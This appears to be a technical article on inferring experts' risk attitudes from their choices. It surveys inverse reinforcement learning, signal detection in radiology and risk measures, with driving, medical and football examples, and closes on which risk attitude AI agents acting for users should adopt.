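A third driver, Cleo, is as skilled as Ben and as risk-neutral as Ana. She crashes in 1 of every 10,000 merges but believes she crashes in 1 of every 1,000, so she scores the merge at −9.98. If she overestimates her crash chance tenfold at every gap, she makes the same choices as the other two. A long enough crash record would distinguish Ana from the other two, but Ben's and Cleo's records would look alike.

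Cleo and Ben both currently merge when their real crash chance is below about 1 in 5,010. If Cleo learned how rarely she crashes, she would accept gaps with a crash chance of up to 1 in 501. Ben already knows his crash chance, so he would keep merging as he does now. A designer might have good reason to copy Ben's caution, which is a preference, but not Cleo's, which comes from a factual error she would want to correct.

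Economists have long worked on the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics that infers what people want from their choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this work together with IRL. In the models it compares, behaviour depends on the rewards a person cares about, the person's beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor that determines how much the future counts. The analyst sees only how often the person takes each action in each situation. For a problem with ten situations and two actions, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers behind the behaviour, but observing the behaviour gives the analyst only 10 numbers.

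The standard model shows where the information is lost. With suitable units, it implies that

log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

where π(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total value the person expects from taking it and continuing from there. Observed choices therefore reveal only differences in Q. Each Q combines what the person wants with what the person thinks will happen. A driver may assign a low Q to merging because a crash seems terrible or because it seems likely.

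Rawat and Rust give a reward function that always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, in which the reward for each action is log π(a | s). This closely resembles the degenerate pair in which the agent's only goal is to do what it does. The reward function can fail when circumstances change, because it mixes the person's goals with the way the original environment worked. Their example is a self-driving car whose designers infer its rewards from city traffic. If the inference doesn't separate preferences from the way city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the countryside.

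To get a unique answer, researchers have to add assumptions or data. A common assumption is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst who assumes this will mistake Cleo for Ben. Rawat and Rust warn that many modern IRL methods make the assumption without stating it, because they learn directly from recorded transitions and never model the person's beliefs. Even with known beliefs and a known discount factor, the analyst still needs some information about the rewards, such as the reward of one action in each situation. For instance, leaving a service might have a reward of zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about a new environment. Alternatively, the analyst can observe the person in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, which identifies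 the rewards up to a constant if the beliefs are right in both.

In some tasks the goal is obvious enough that researchers can assume it and infer the expert's beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers in which the researchers assumed that winning a game is worth 1 and losing it 0. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they inferred what the players believed about their chances after different serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' less-than-optimal choices. Because a game has only two possible outcomes, every rising utility curve favours the option with the higher chance of winning, so a server's risk attitude can't be confused with beliefs.

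Experts' beliefs can be systematically wrong, so assuming rational expectations by default is risky. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which professional radiologists received AI predictions, extra information about the patient, or both. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. An analyst who assumed their beliefs were correct would have to attribute the resulting decisions to odd preferences about missed diagnoses and false alarms.

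### Using outcomes to measure skill

Medicine also offers a well-developed way to separate skill from willingness to act. Signal detection theory describes an expert who has to sort cases into two kinds, such as ill and healthy patients, from imperfect evidence. Suppose each patient produces evidence of some strength. Among healthy patients it averages 0, among ill patients it averages d, and in both groups it varies around the average in a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The expert flags a patient as ill when the evidence exceeds a threshold t. The sensitivity d measures how well the expert can tell the groups apart, and the threshold sets how much evidence the expert demands. Then

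share of ill patients caught = Φ(d − t)

share of healthy patients flagged = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

An expert with sensitivity 2 and threshold 1 catches 84% of ill patients and flags 16% of healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises these rates to 93% and 31%. An expert with sensitivity 1 and threshold 0 also catches 84% of ill patients, but flags 50% of healthy ones. An analyst can calculate the sensitivity and the threshold from the two rates together.

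The decisions alone would not be enough to tell skill from risk attitude. If 10% of patients are ill, the expert with sensitivity 2 and threshold 1 flags 23% of all patients. An expert with sensitivity 1 and a threshold of about 0.87 also flags 23%, but catches only 55% of the ill ones. These two experts would look the same in a record of how often each flags a patient, so the analyst has to find out which patients were ill.

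A low threshold doesn't necessarily show that an expert is more afraid of missing an illness. If q is the share of patients who are ill, and one missed case is as bad as w false alarms, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln( (1 − q) / (q × w) )

The best threshold therefore depends on both skill and the costs. The table assumes that 10% of patients are ill, and its last column gives the value of w that makes each threshold best.

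| Sensitivity | Threshold | Ill patients caught | Healthy patients flagged | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% | 15 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 24 |

The experts in the second and fourth rows weigh the two errors the same way. The less skilled one flags more than twice as many healthy patients, because that is the only way to miss so few ill ones. A diagnostic system with a sensitivity of 2 that copied the fourth expert's threshold would flag far too many people.

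Real examiners differ in both skill and threshold. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) applied this analysis to six examiners who classified ultrasound findings in the parotid gland, a salivary gland near the ear, as malignant or not. The best examiner had a sensitivity of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 3.27). The two weakest had sensitivities of 0.97 and 0.83, with upper confidence limits of 1.47 and 1.34, and were also the most willing to call a finding malignant. Six examiners are too few to establish a general link between low skill and a low threshold, but someone who looked only at how often each examiner suspected cancer might have taken these two for the most cautious.

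### How the radiologist study separated the two

Economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) studied a harder case, in which nobody knew every patient's true condition. Radiologists read chest X-rays to decide whether a patient has pneumonia, and some diagnose it much more often than others. The difference might come from their skill, from how much they mind each kind of error, or from the patients they see.

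The researchers used records from hospitals for US veterans, where patients who arrive at about the same time go to whichever radiologist is available. Within a hospital and a period, the assignment is close to random, so each radiologist should see about the same share of patients with pneumonia. The records showed how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia and how often they likely missed it, meaning that a patient they had not diagnosed received the diagnosis within the next ten days. The records did not directly show false alarms, because a patient who gets antibiotics and recovers may or may not have had pneumonia.

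Random assignment makes up for part of that gap. Let S be the share of patients who have pneumonia, D the share a radiologist diagnoses and M the share the radiologist misses. Then

correct diagnoses = S − M

false alarms = D − (S − M)

Suppose one radiologist diagnoses a disease in 10% of patients and misses it in 1%, while another diagnoses it in 12% and misses it in 2%. The share of patients who have the disease is unknown, but it is the same for both radiologists. The second radiologist therefore makes fewer correct diagnoses, by 1% of all patients, and more false alarms, by 3%. A lower threshold for diagnosis can't explain this, since it would have caught more cases, so the second radiologist must be less accurate.

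Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that, on average, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. A radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnoses would diagnose 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th would diagnose 12.3%. The 10th and 90th percentiles for misses were 0.2% and 1.8%. According to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, the study covered more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. It accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates.

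The finding that skill varies depends on two relatively weak assumptions, that assignment is nearly random and that a missed case is equally likely to come to light whoever read the first X-ray. The percentages also depend on assuming a model close to signal detection, in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and chooses the best threshold given their own accuracy and how they weigh the two errors.

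That last step would go wrong if the expert misjudged their own skill. Suppose an expert with sensitivity 1 regards a miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% of patients are again ill. The right threshold is −0.5, but an expert who believes their sensitivity is 2 will choose 0.5. An analyst who measures the sensitivity correctly and assumes that the expert knows it will conclude that the expert regards a miss as only 9 times as bad, mistaking overconfidence for less concern about missed cases. So even when outcomes reveal an expert's skill, the threshold alone cannot separate their beliefs about that skill from their preferences.

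### What the recordings would need to contain

Recordings for imitation learning often contain situations and actions and little else. To tell Ana, Ben and Cleo apart, an analyst would need more.

Outcomes distinguish Ana from the other two, but slowly, because crashes are rare. Ana has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 merges without a crash, and Ben and Cleo each have a 90% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence of skill. Over 10,000 merges, Ana would crash about ten times and the others about once each. Near misses are more frequent and could give an earlier indication, as long as they predict crashes equally well for every driver. An observer also can't see the outcome of an option that a person turned down. A driver who waits leaves no evidence of how the merge would have gone, just as a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia leaves little evidence of whether the patient had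 it.

Crash records are comparable only if the drivers face similar gaps. If a company sends its best drivers into the worst traffic, Ben may crash as often as Ana. The veterans' hospitals dealt with this by near-random assignment, and a simulator can do it by giving every driver the same sequence of events, as Singh and colleagues did. Where neither is possible, the recordings need to describe each situation in enough detail for an analyst to compare drivers who faced similar ones.

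To tell the three drivers apart by varying the stakes, the analyst needs a risk whose odds don't depend on how well someone drives. Doubling the penalty for a crash would not help, because the drivers would still agree at every gap. Suppose instead that a shortcut over a bridge saves 20 seconds, but 1 time in 100 the bridge is closed and the driver loses 1,000 seconds. The expected delay is 0.99 × (−20) + 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.8 seconds, so Ana and Cleo take the shortcut. For Ben the CVaR is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.09 × (−20)) / 0.1 = 82 seconds, so he avoids it. If all three know the odds, this choice and the crash records are enough to tell them apart.

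| Driver | Risk attitude | Real crash chance | Believed crash chance | Expected crashes in 10,000 merges | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | risk-neutral | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | yes |
| Ben | CVaR, worst 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | no |
| Cleo | risk-neutral | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | yes |

The analyst should also record what each person stands to gain or lose, to avoid mistaking the insured driver for a bold one.

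Where no such shortcut exists, the analyst can ask people what they believe. Ben would estimate his chance of crashing at 1 in 10,000 and Cleo would estimate hers at 1 in 1,000, and their crash records would show that only Ben is right. But few drivers can reliably estimate the chance of an event they may never have experienced. They may find it easier to say which of two gaps is more dangerous, or how often they expect to brake hard, and the analyst can check the braking estimate against the recordings within days.

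## Inferring an expert's risk attitude from choices

Risk-sensitive IRL infers how an expert weighs uncertain outcomes, sometimes together with the expert's goal. The analyst specifies the possible outcomes of each action and, in most methods, their probabilities. The method then searches for the risk attitude under which the expert's recorded choices are best or nearly best. The analyst can use this attitude to predict what the expert would do in new situations.

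Much of this work goes back to *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a method that can recover any of a broad class of risk attitudes. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed one formula for the expert's risk attitude and fitted its parameters. Singh and colleagues then extended the method to drivers who plan several moves ahead.

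### Coherent risk measures and the risk envelope

Both papers assume that the expert scores uncertain costs with a coherent risk measure, written ρ. A rule is coherent if it obeys four axioms, which Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999:

- Monotonicity: if Z never costs more than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. A certain extra delay of five seconds adds exactly five to the score.
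- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λ × ρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the score.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Taking on two uncertain costs together is never worse than the sum of the two separately, so spreading risks can only help.

The expected cost and CVaR satisfy all four. The driver who counts losses double breaks the second, because adding a guaranteed delay of 5 to a guaranteed delay of 10 raises this driver's score from 20 to 30.

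Artzner and colleagues also proved that every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i) × Z(i)

Here Z(i) is the cost if event i happens, q is a probability distribution over the events, and P is the risk envelope, a set of such distributions. The expert acts as if the worst distribution in P were the true one. As *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) points out, each coherent risk measure has exactly one envelope, so finding the expert's envelope identifies their risk attitude.

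The envelope of Ana, the risk-neutral driver, contains a single distribution, with a crash chance of 1 in 1,000. Ben minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, so his envelope contains every crash chance from zero up to ten times his real chance of 1 in 10,000. The worst of these is 1 in 1,000, so he scores the merge as Ana does. A driver whose envelope contained every possible distribution would consider only the crash and never merge.

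### How each choice trims the envelope

In the simplest version of the method, the analyst knows the expert's costs, which events can happen, and how each action and event changes the situation. This version assumes that the expert also knows these things, but not the probabilities of the events.

Suppose a driver chooses how many car lengths, g, to stay behind another car. The ideal gap is 8 if the lead car brakes and 2 if it doesn't, and the cost is the squared distance from the ideal. If braking has probability q, the expected cost is

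q × (8 − g)² + (1 − q) × (g − 2)²

and the best gap is 2 + 6q. A risk-neutral driver who knows that q is 0.3 would keep a gap of 3.8. The analyst sees this driver keep a gap of 4.4, and reasons as follows.

1. A gap of 4.4 is best when q is 0.4.
2. At that probability, its expected cost is 0.4 × 12.96 + 0.6 × 5.76 = 8.64.
3. The envelope can't contain any q that would make the expected cost of this gap higher than 8.64. Braking is the more expensive event here, so this excludes every q above 0.4.

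The third step works because the driver prepares for the worst distribution in the envelope. If the envelope had reached 0.5, the driver would have dropped back to 5 car lengths.

When there are more than two events, several distributions may make the observed action the best one. The method picks the one with the highest expected cost by solving a linear programme (maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints), which computers do quickly. The method starts with the set of all possible distributions, and each observed choice removes part of it. If the model of the expert is right, the remaining set always contains the true envelope.

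In an artificial problem with three possible events, Singh and colleagues found that the remaining set closely matched the true envelope after about 20 choices. They also proved that, for suitably curved costs, unlimited choices from across a range of situations are enough to predict everything the expert would do in that range. The predictions can be perfect even if the recovered envelope is too large. In the example, a driver whose envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps the same gap as one whose envelope contains only 0.4. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to observe a situation where braking is the better event, perhaps because the driver has fallen far behind and wants to catch up.

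The method starts with every distribution and removes some, so an expert looks extremely cautious when the analyst has little data about them. The method also can't restore a distribution it has removed. If the driver once follows at 3.8 car lengths through inattention, the method will permanently exclude every q above 0.3. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it handles outliers and changes of policy badly.

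### Inferring the costs as well

Usually the analyst doesn't know the expert's costs either. Majumdar and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the lead car and abruptness of control. Positive homogeneity means the overall scale of the costs doesn't affect choices, so the weights can be set to add up to one.

The calculation is no longer linear, because it now contains products of two unknowns, the probability q(j) of an event and the weight c(h) on a feature. Treating each product as a single unknown, z(j, h) = q(j) × c(h), makes it linear again. Adding up z over all events then gives the weights, and adding it up over all features gives the probabilities. This is exact only if every z is such a product, which the linear programme doesn't enforce. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the different corners of the solution give similar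 weights. In an artificial test with three features and 200 choices, the corners gave similar weights, which were close to the true ones.

Inference is also harder in driving because a driver plans for several things the lead car might do, but the analyst sees the response to only one. Majumdar and colleagues divide each decision into two phases, preparing for the lead car's next move and reacting to it, then calculate how the driver would have reacted to the moves that didn't happen. This calculation becomes intractable when the driver looks more than one move ahead, so Singh and colleagues used a likelihood method instead of trimming the set of possible risk attitudes.

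The likelihood method uses an envelope with a fixed number of flat sides that can move in and out. In the driving experiment, these sides were an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of the lead car's moves. For every manoeuvre u that the driver could make, the method computes a risk-adjusted cost τ(u), and it assumes that the driver chooses u with probability

P(u) = exp(−β × τ(u)) / Σ exp(−β × τ(u′))

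where the sum runs over all the available manoeuvres u′ and β sets how reliably the driver picks the cheapest. A computer then adjusts the limits and the cost weights to make the recorded manoeuvres as probable as possible. One careless choice now has only a small effect on the result. In exchange, Singh and colleagues lose the guarantee that the fitted envelope contains the true one.

### The driving experiments

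Majumdar and colleagues tested the trimming method on ten people who used a joystick to follow a lead car. The lead car chose a new speed or direction at random every two seconds, and a bar on the screen counted down to each change. One participant dropped back just before every change and closed up again afterwards, while another stayed close throughout. After one minute of training data per person, the method predicted the gap between the cars better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, with improvements of up to about 30%.

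For one participant, the risk-sensitive model did much worse than the risk-neutral model, with an average error of 11.6 compared with 5.6. The envelope inferred for this person covered almost every possible distribution, which implies extreme caution. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that one minute of data may have been too little, in which case the apparent caution would be a result of missing data.

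Singh and colleagues used the likelihood method in their more realistic driving simulator, which had a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly carried on, sped up or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Each participant drove for about a minute to get used to the simulator, another minute to provide training data, and a third to test the predictions.

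The participant who stayed six car lengths back drove as if the probability of braking were between 0.5 and 0.85. For this person, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap 22% more accurately than the risk-neutral one, the largest improvement among the ten participants. The smallest improvement was 2.6%, for a driver who seemed close to risk-neutral, and the median was about 10%.

The average also does not show where the risk-sensitive model helped. For the cautious participant, the risk-neutral model did clearly better at four moments, all when the cars were five or six lengths apart and there was little danger of a collision. At one moment when they were less than four lengths apart, the driver braked. The risk-sensitive model had given this a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model had predicted that the driver would get even closer.

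Both models were tested on the same minute of driving, which neither had been trained on, so the improvement isn't just a closer fit to the training data. But the risk-sensitive model has more parameters, and some of them may compensate for errors in the researchers' hand-picked cost features instead of capturing the driver's risk attitude.

### Whether the envelope measures attitude or belief

Neither team told participants how likely each of the lead car's moves was. The cautious driver in the simulator may have known that the lead car would brake with a probability of about 0.3 and deliberately planned for worse odds, as Ben would. Or the driver may have misjudged the odds, like Cleo.

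The lower end of the fitted range suggests that this driver exaggerates how often the lead car brakes. A cautious driver who knew the odds would have an envelope that includes the true distribution, as Ben's does, and would never score an uncertain cost below its true average. This driver's envelope starts at 0.5 and leaves out the true probability, 0.3. Suppose someone offers the driver a bet that pays 100 if the lead car brakes next. The bet is worth 30 on average, but even the worst distribution in the envelope makes it worth 50, so the driver should be willing to pay up to 50, and caution can't explain overpaying for a bet.

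The clue is weak because the lower end of the range is hard to measure. Braking was nearly always the bad event for a driver following closely, so the driving contains little information about how low the driver's probability might go. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the prediction errors for this participant to slight overfitting of the envelope's limits.

Inexperience could account for part of the exaggeration. The lead car makes about 40 moves a minute and brakes on about 12 of them. Someone who counted 12 brakings in 40 moves could reasonably estimate the probability of braking at anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.46. After seeing 3 in the first 10 moves, the range would be about 0.07 to 0.65. In the joystick game, the lead car slowed with a probability of only 0.025, or less than once a minute on average. Majumdar and colleagues note that participants had so little experience of this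 that they may have misjudged how sharply the car would slow.

A second simulator participant's driving makes it even harder to interpret the envelope as a set of beliefs. The fitted envelope assigned a very low probability to the lead car braking and barely constrained the probability of it accelerating. Yet this participant braked early several times to keep a safe distance, which makes little sense for someone who expects the lead car almost never to brake. Singh and colleagues attribute the early braking to uncertainty about acceleration. It may be safer to treat the envelope as a summary of past behaviour that helps predict future behaviour.

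The inferred envelope can also reflect skill. The model assumed that every participant took 0.7 seconds to prepare for each move and 0.8 seconds to react. Someone who kept a larger gap because they were slow to brake would have looked risk-averse.

A follow-up experiment could separate risk attitude from belief by telling half the participants the odds. If the cautious participants in that half then moved closer, their caution had come at least partly from mistaken or uncertain beliefs. Asking everyone to estimate the odds, or offering the bet on braking, would be a second check.

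### Choosing which choices to observe

More recordings of ordinary following would not reveal the lower end of the envelope. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) address this problem in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by selecting the events the expert has to respond to. Their method favours events that are likely to reveal a part of the envelope's boundary that earlier choices left undetermined. In their experiments, the estimates still converged on the right answer, and they did so faster and with less variation than without this selection.

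Later researchers widened the range of things an analyst can choose. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, the analyst asks the agent questions instead of waiting for informative behaviour. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the analyst chooses whole environments to learn a reward function from as few demonstrations as possible. That paper deals with rewards, not risk attitudes, but the same practical reasoning applies to both, since changing a simulator is often much cheaper than an expert's time.

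### Gains and losses from a reference point

A coherent risk measure can't describe someone who is cautious about gains and takes chances to avoid losses. Psychologists have often found this pattern, and prospect theory was developed to describe it. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built an IRL method around the theory's value function:

v(y) = k₊ × (y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y is above y₀

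v(y) = −k₋ × (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ otherwise

The reference point y₀ separates gains from losses, the two k values set how much gains and losses count, and the two exponents set how the curve bends on each side. With both exponents at 0.5, k₊ at 1 and k₋ at 2, a person whose reference point is 0 still takes a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Someone who was counting on 11 has a reference point of 11 and sees the sure 5 as a loss of 6. The sure 5 then scores −4.90 and the gamble −3.32, so this person gambles.

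Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that the expert learns the value Q(x, a) of each action a in each situation x by trial and error. After each step, the value changes by

α × ( v(y) − v₀ ), with y = r + γ × max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)

The surprise y is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation x′, minus the value the expert expected. The learning rate α sets the size of each change, γ is the discount factor, and v₀ is a fixed level, usually zero. For the driver who counts losses double, the value of merging settles just below 0, so the driver waits, as before.

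The inverse method starts with a guess at the curve's parameters, computes all the Q values, and converts them into probabilities of choosing each action. It then calculates how these probabilities change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices more likely. Ratliff and Mazumdar show that, in each situation, the error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of choices observed there. They demonstrate the method on a standard grid puzzle and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to changing prices, using prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company's data.

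Singh and colleagues object that the analyst has to choose the family of value functions beforehand. They add that the method must solve the whole decision problem again at every adjustment, which is slow for large problems. But a few parameters are easier to interpret than the shape of an envelope.

Nine years later, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, used a version of prospect theory to learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A simulated teacher repeatedly says which of two actions it prefers for a robot moving through a crowd, and each action can lead to several outcomes. Their version of the theory also distorts probabilities:

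w(p) = exp( −(−ln p)^δ )

For their most risk-sensitive teacher, δ is 0.5, so a 1% chance of a collision counts as about 12%.

One learner assumed a risk-neutral teacher, and another inferred the reward weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. Each did best when its assumption matched the teacher. The first learner kept choosing worse actions than the second when the teacher was risk-sensitive, even as it received more comparisons, while the second learner's extra parameters made it do worse when the teacher was risk-neutral. All the teachers were computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show which assumption suits people better. It also scored the learners on the actions they chose, and a learner can choose well without having separated the teacher's goals from its risk attitude.

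### Utility and the reward so far

The utility functions that Lazzati and Metelli fit can explain why someone with nothing might take a sure 50 euros over a gamble on 150, but choose the gamble after winning 1,000. Suppose the gamble pays 150 euros half the time and nothing otherwise, and the person's utility is the square root of their total money. Starting with nothing, the sure 50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12, so the person takes the sure amount. Starting with 1,000 euros, the utilities are 32.40 and 32.77, so the same person gambles. At higher totals, the curve is almost straight over the range of these payoffs, so the person chooses nearly by expected value, which is 75 euros for the gamble.

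Majumdar's and Singh's models can't reproduce this switch. At each decision, they apply the risk measure only to the costs still to come, so the expert's past gains or losses just add the same constant to every option. Because the risk measure is translation invariant, that constant doesn't change which option is better.

An algorithm that finds the best policy for a given utility curve has to track the total reward so far as well as the current situation. The number of possible totals grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid. One of their two algorithms checks whether a proposed curve fits the expert by computing the highest expected utility achievable under that curve and subtracting the expert's expected utility. A difference close to zero means a good fit.

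The other algorithm searches for a curve that fits, starting with any rising curve. It finds the best policy for the current curve and compares that policy's return distribution with the expert's. It then lowers the curve at totals the policy reaches more often than the expert, raises it at totals the expert reaches more often, and repeats. The field now uses return distributions more widely, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to IRL in general.

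Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward. The participants gave an answer for each situation, step and accumulated amount, and ten of the 15 changed their choices depending on the amount. All the participants knew the odds, so mistaken beliefs about them are a less likely explanation than in the driving experiments. The sample was small and came from one lab, though, and the choices were hypothetical. The finding supports models that include the reward so far, but it doesn't show that a utility curve is the right model, because a reference point that stays fixed while the winnings grow could produce the same pattern.

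### Caution among American football coaches

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea outside the laboratory, to professional football coaches. A team in the National Football League has four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, the coach can go for it, but the opponents get the ball if the attempt fails. The safer options are to try a field goal, worth three points, or to punt, which gives up the ball but leaves the opponents further from scoring. For decades, statistical models have recommended going for it more often than coaches do.

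The researchers assume that each coach picks the option with the highest τ-quantile, which is the value that the result falls below with probability τ. The 0.5-quantile is the median, and a low τ means the coach is cautious. The value of a result is any points scored immediately plus the expected points difference over the rest of the game.

Suppose that going for it is worth 3 points with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise, and that a punt is worth −0.5 for certain. Going for it is worth 1 point on average, so a risk-neutral coach would choose it. A coach with τ = 0.3 compares the 0.3-quantiles, −2 and −0.5, and punts. Every coach with τ below 0.4 would do the same, so the punt shows only that τ is below 0.4. A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If failure were worth −20 points instead of −2, a coach with τ = 0.5 would still go for it.

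Sandholtz and colleagues used play-by-play records from the 2014 to 2022 seasons to look for the τ that was inconsistent with the fewest decisions. They fitted a separate τ for each half of the field because coaches seemed to behave differently in the two. With the field divided into three or more areas, the data could no longer be used to identify a single risk attitude for each.

The fitted quantiles were generally low. In their team's own half, no coach's typical quantile was higher than a risk-neutral policy's, however likely the team was to win. In the opponents' half, coaches took more risks, and about half of those whose teams were likely to lose were risk-seeking. Coaches also became bolder over the nine seasons, especially in the opponents' half.

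The researchers also applied the method to the recommendations of a computer program whose only goal is to maximise the chance of winning. The program, too, came out as more risk-tolerant in the opponents' half, although its goal is the same in both halves. Some of the difference between the halves in the coaches' results may therefore come from the method or the data rather than from the coaches' attitudes.

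The researchers suspect that team skill is part of the reason. They had too little data to estimate each team's chances separately, so they used league averages. Teams that are likely to succeed go for it on fourth down more often, which makes the average success rate too high for weaker teams. A weak team's coach who punts because the attempt would probably fail will therefore look timid. Coaches also rarely go for it in some situations, so the researchers filled the gaps with third-down results. The records also round distances to whole yards, so two inches and almost two yards can look the same in the data, though a coach can tell them apart.

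More cautious coaches gained fewer points on fourth down, even after adjusting for the team's overall strength. An increase of 0.1 in τ was associated with about 0.08 more points per decision. However, τ accounted for only about 5% of the variation, and a general rating of team strength may not capture how good a team is at short, difficult plays. The result is consistent with excessive caution but doesn't prove it. Sandholtz and colleagues also accept that a coach's real objective may include things such as doing what other coaches do.

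The table compares what the analyst must supply for each method. None of the methods estimates the expert's skill, so the analyst can mistake unusual ability or an unusual handicap for a risk attitude.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Risk model | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Possible events, their effects, cost features | Any coherent risk measure, found by trimming | Ten people in a joystick driving game |
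| Singh and colleagues | Possible events, their effects, cost features | Coherent risk measure with adjustable limits | Ten people in a driving simulator |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Rewards, odds, family of value functions | Prospect-theory value function | Grid puzzle; ride-sharing model with real prices and travel times |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Rewards, odds or a simulator to estimate them | Any rising utility curve over the total reward | 15 lab members; simulated experts |
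| Sandholtz and colleagues | Points for each score, league-average odds | One quantile for each half of the field | Nine seasons of professional football |
| Tung and colleagues | Outcome features, simulated odds | Prospect theory with distorted probabilities | Simulated teachers |

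## Deciding what risk attitude the system should have

A system is too bold or too timid only relative to a target risk attitude, and even a perfect estimate of an expert's attitude would not show whether it should be that target. The main candidates are the expert's attitude, the user's attitude, the attitude of the people exposed to the risk, a regulator's standard, and risk neutrality.

These targets can lead to different choices at the merge. Suppose the system has a 1-in-3,000 chance of crashing if it takes a certain gap. A risk-neutral system merges, because its limit is 1 in 501. A system with Ben's attitude waits, because his limit is about 1 in 5,010. A regulator who forbids merges with a crash chance above 1 in 2,000 would allow this one. The same regulator would forbid a merge with a crash chance of 1 in 1,000, which a risk-neutral system would take.

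Imitation learning makes the demonstrator's risk attitude the default. The best argument for keeping it is that experienced people may respond to dangers that designers forgot to include in the reward function. This argument is most convincing when the system will do the same job as the demonstrator, about as well, and for the same people.

### Acting for a user

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two ways to think of an AI agent that books travel, invests money or sends emails with little supervision. A proxy represents its user, so it should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developers can choose its risk attitude or offer users several to choose from.

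The choice between them depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on one very risky bet, and wins. The client has lost nothing if their caution is only a strategy for having enough money, but if they dislike the gambling itself, they would still object to what the adviser did. Clatterbuck and colleagues associate the view that caution is only a strategy with tools, and the view that people dislike risk itself with proxies.

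A risk-neutral agent would take more risk than most of its users would. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which, depending on the condition, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and 13–29% were risk-neutral.

Copying users is difficult partly because a person's attitudes can conflict. Someone who avoids every short-term loss may end up with too little money in retirement, which they also fear. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite figures from the broker Charles Schwab showing that $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to $389,519 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest losses along the way were 14.0% and 44.4%, respectively. A menu with figures like these lets users see the consequences before choosing. Similarly, passengers tend to want an automated car to drive more defensively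 than they drive themselves, so copying their driving would not give them the ride they want.

### People who bear the risk without choosing it

Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is so averse to being late that their car drives 30 mph over the speed limit. This serves the passenger but endangers everyone else. Those other people have a strong claim to a say, because they may be hurt and gain nothing from the passenger's punctuality. However, they disagree with each other about risk, and if the most cautious of them had a veto, no car could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a way to avoid this problem, which is to treat exposing someone to a risk as acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits them. Pedestrians, for example, may accept some danger from traffic because they too rely on buses and deliveries.

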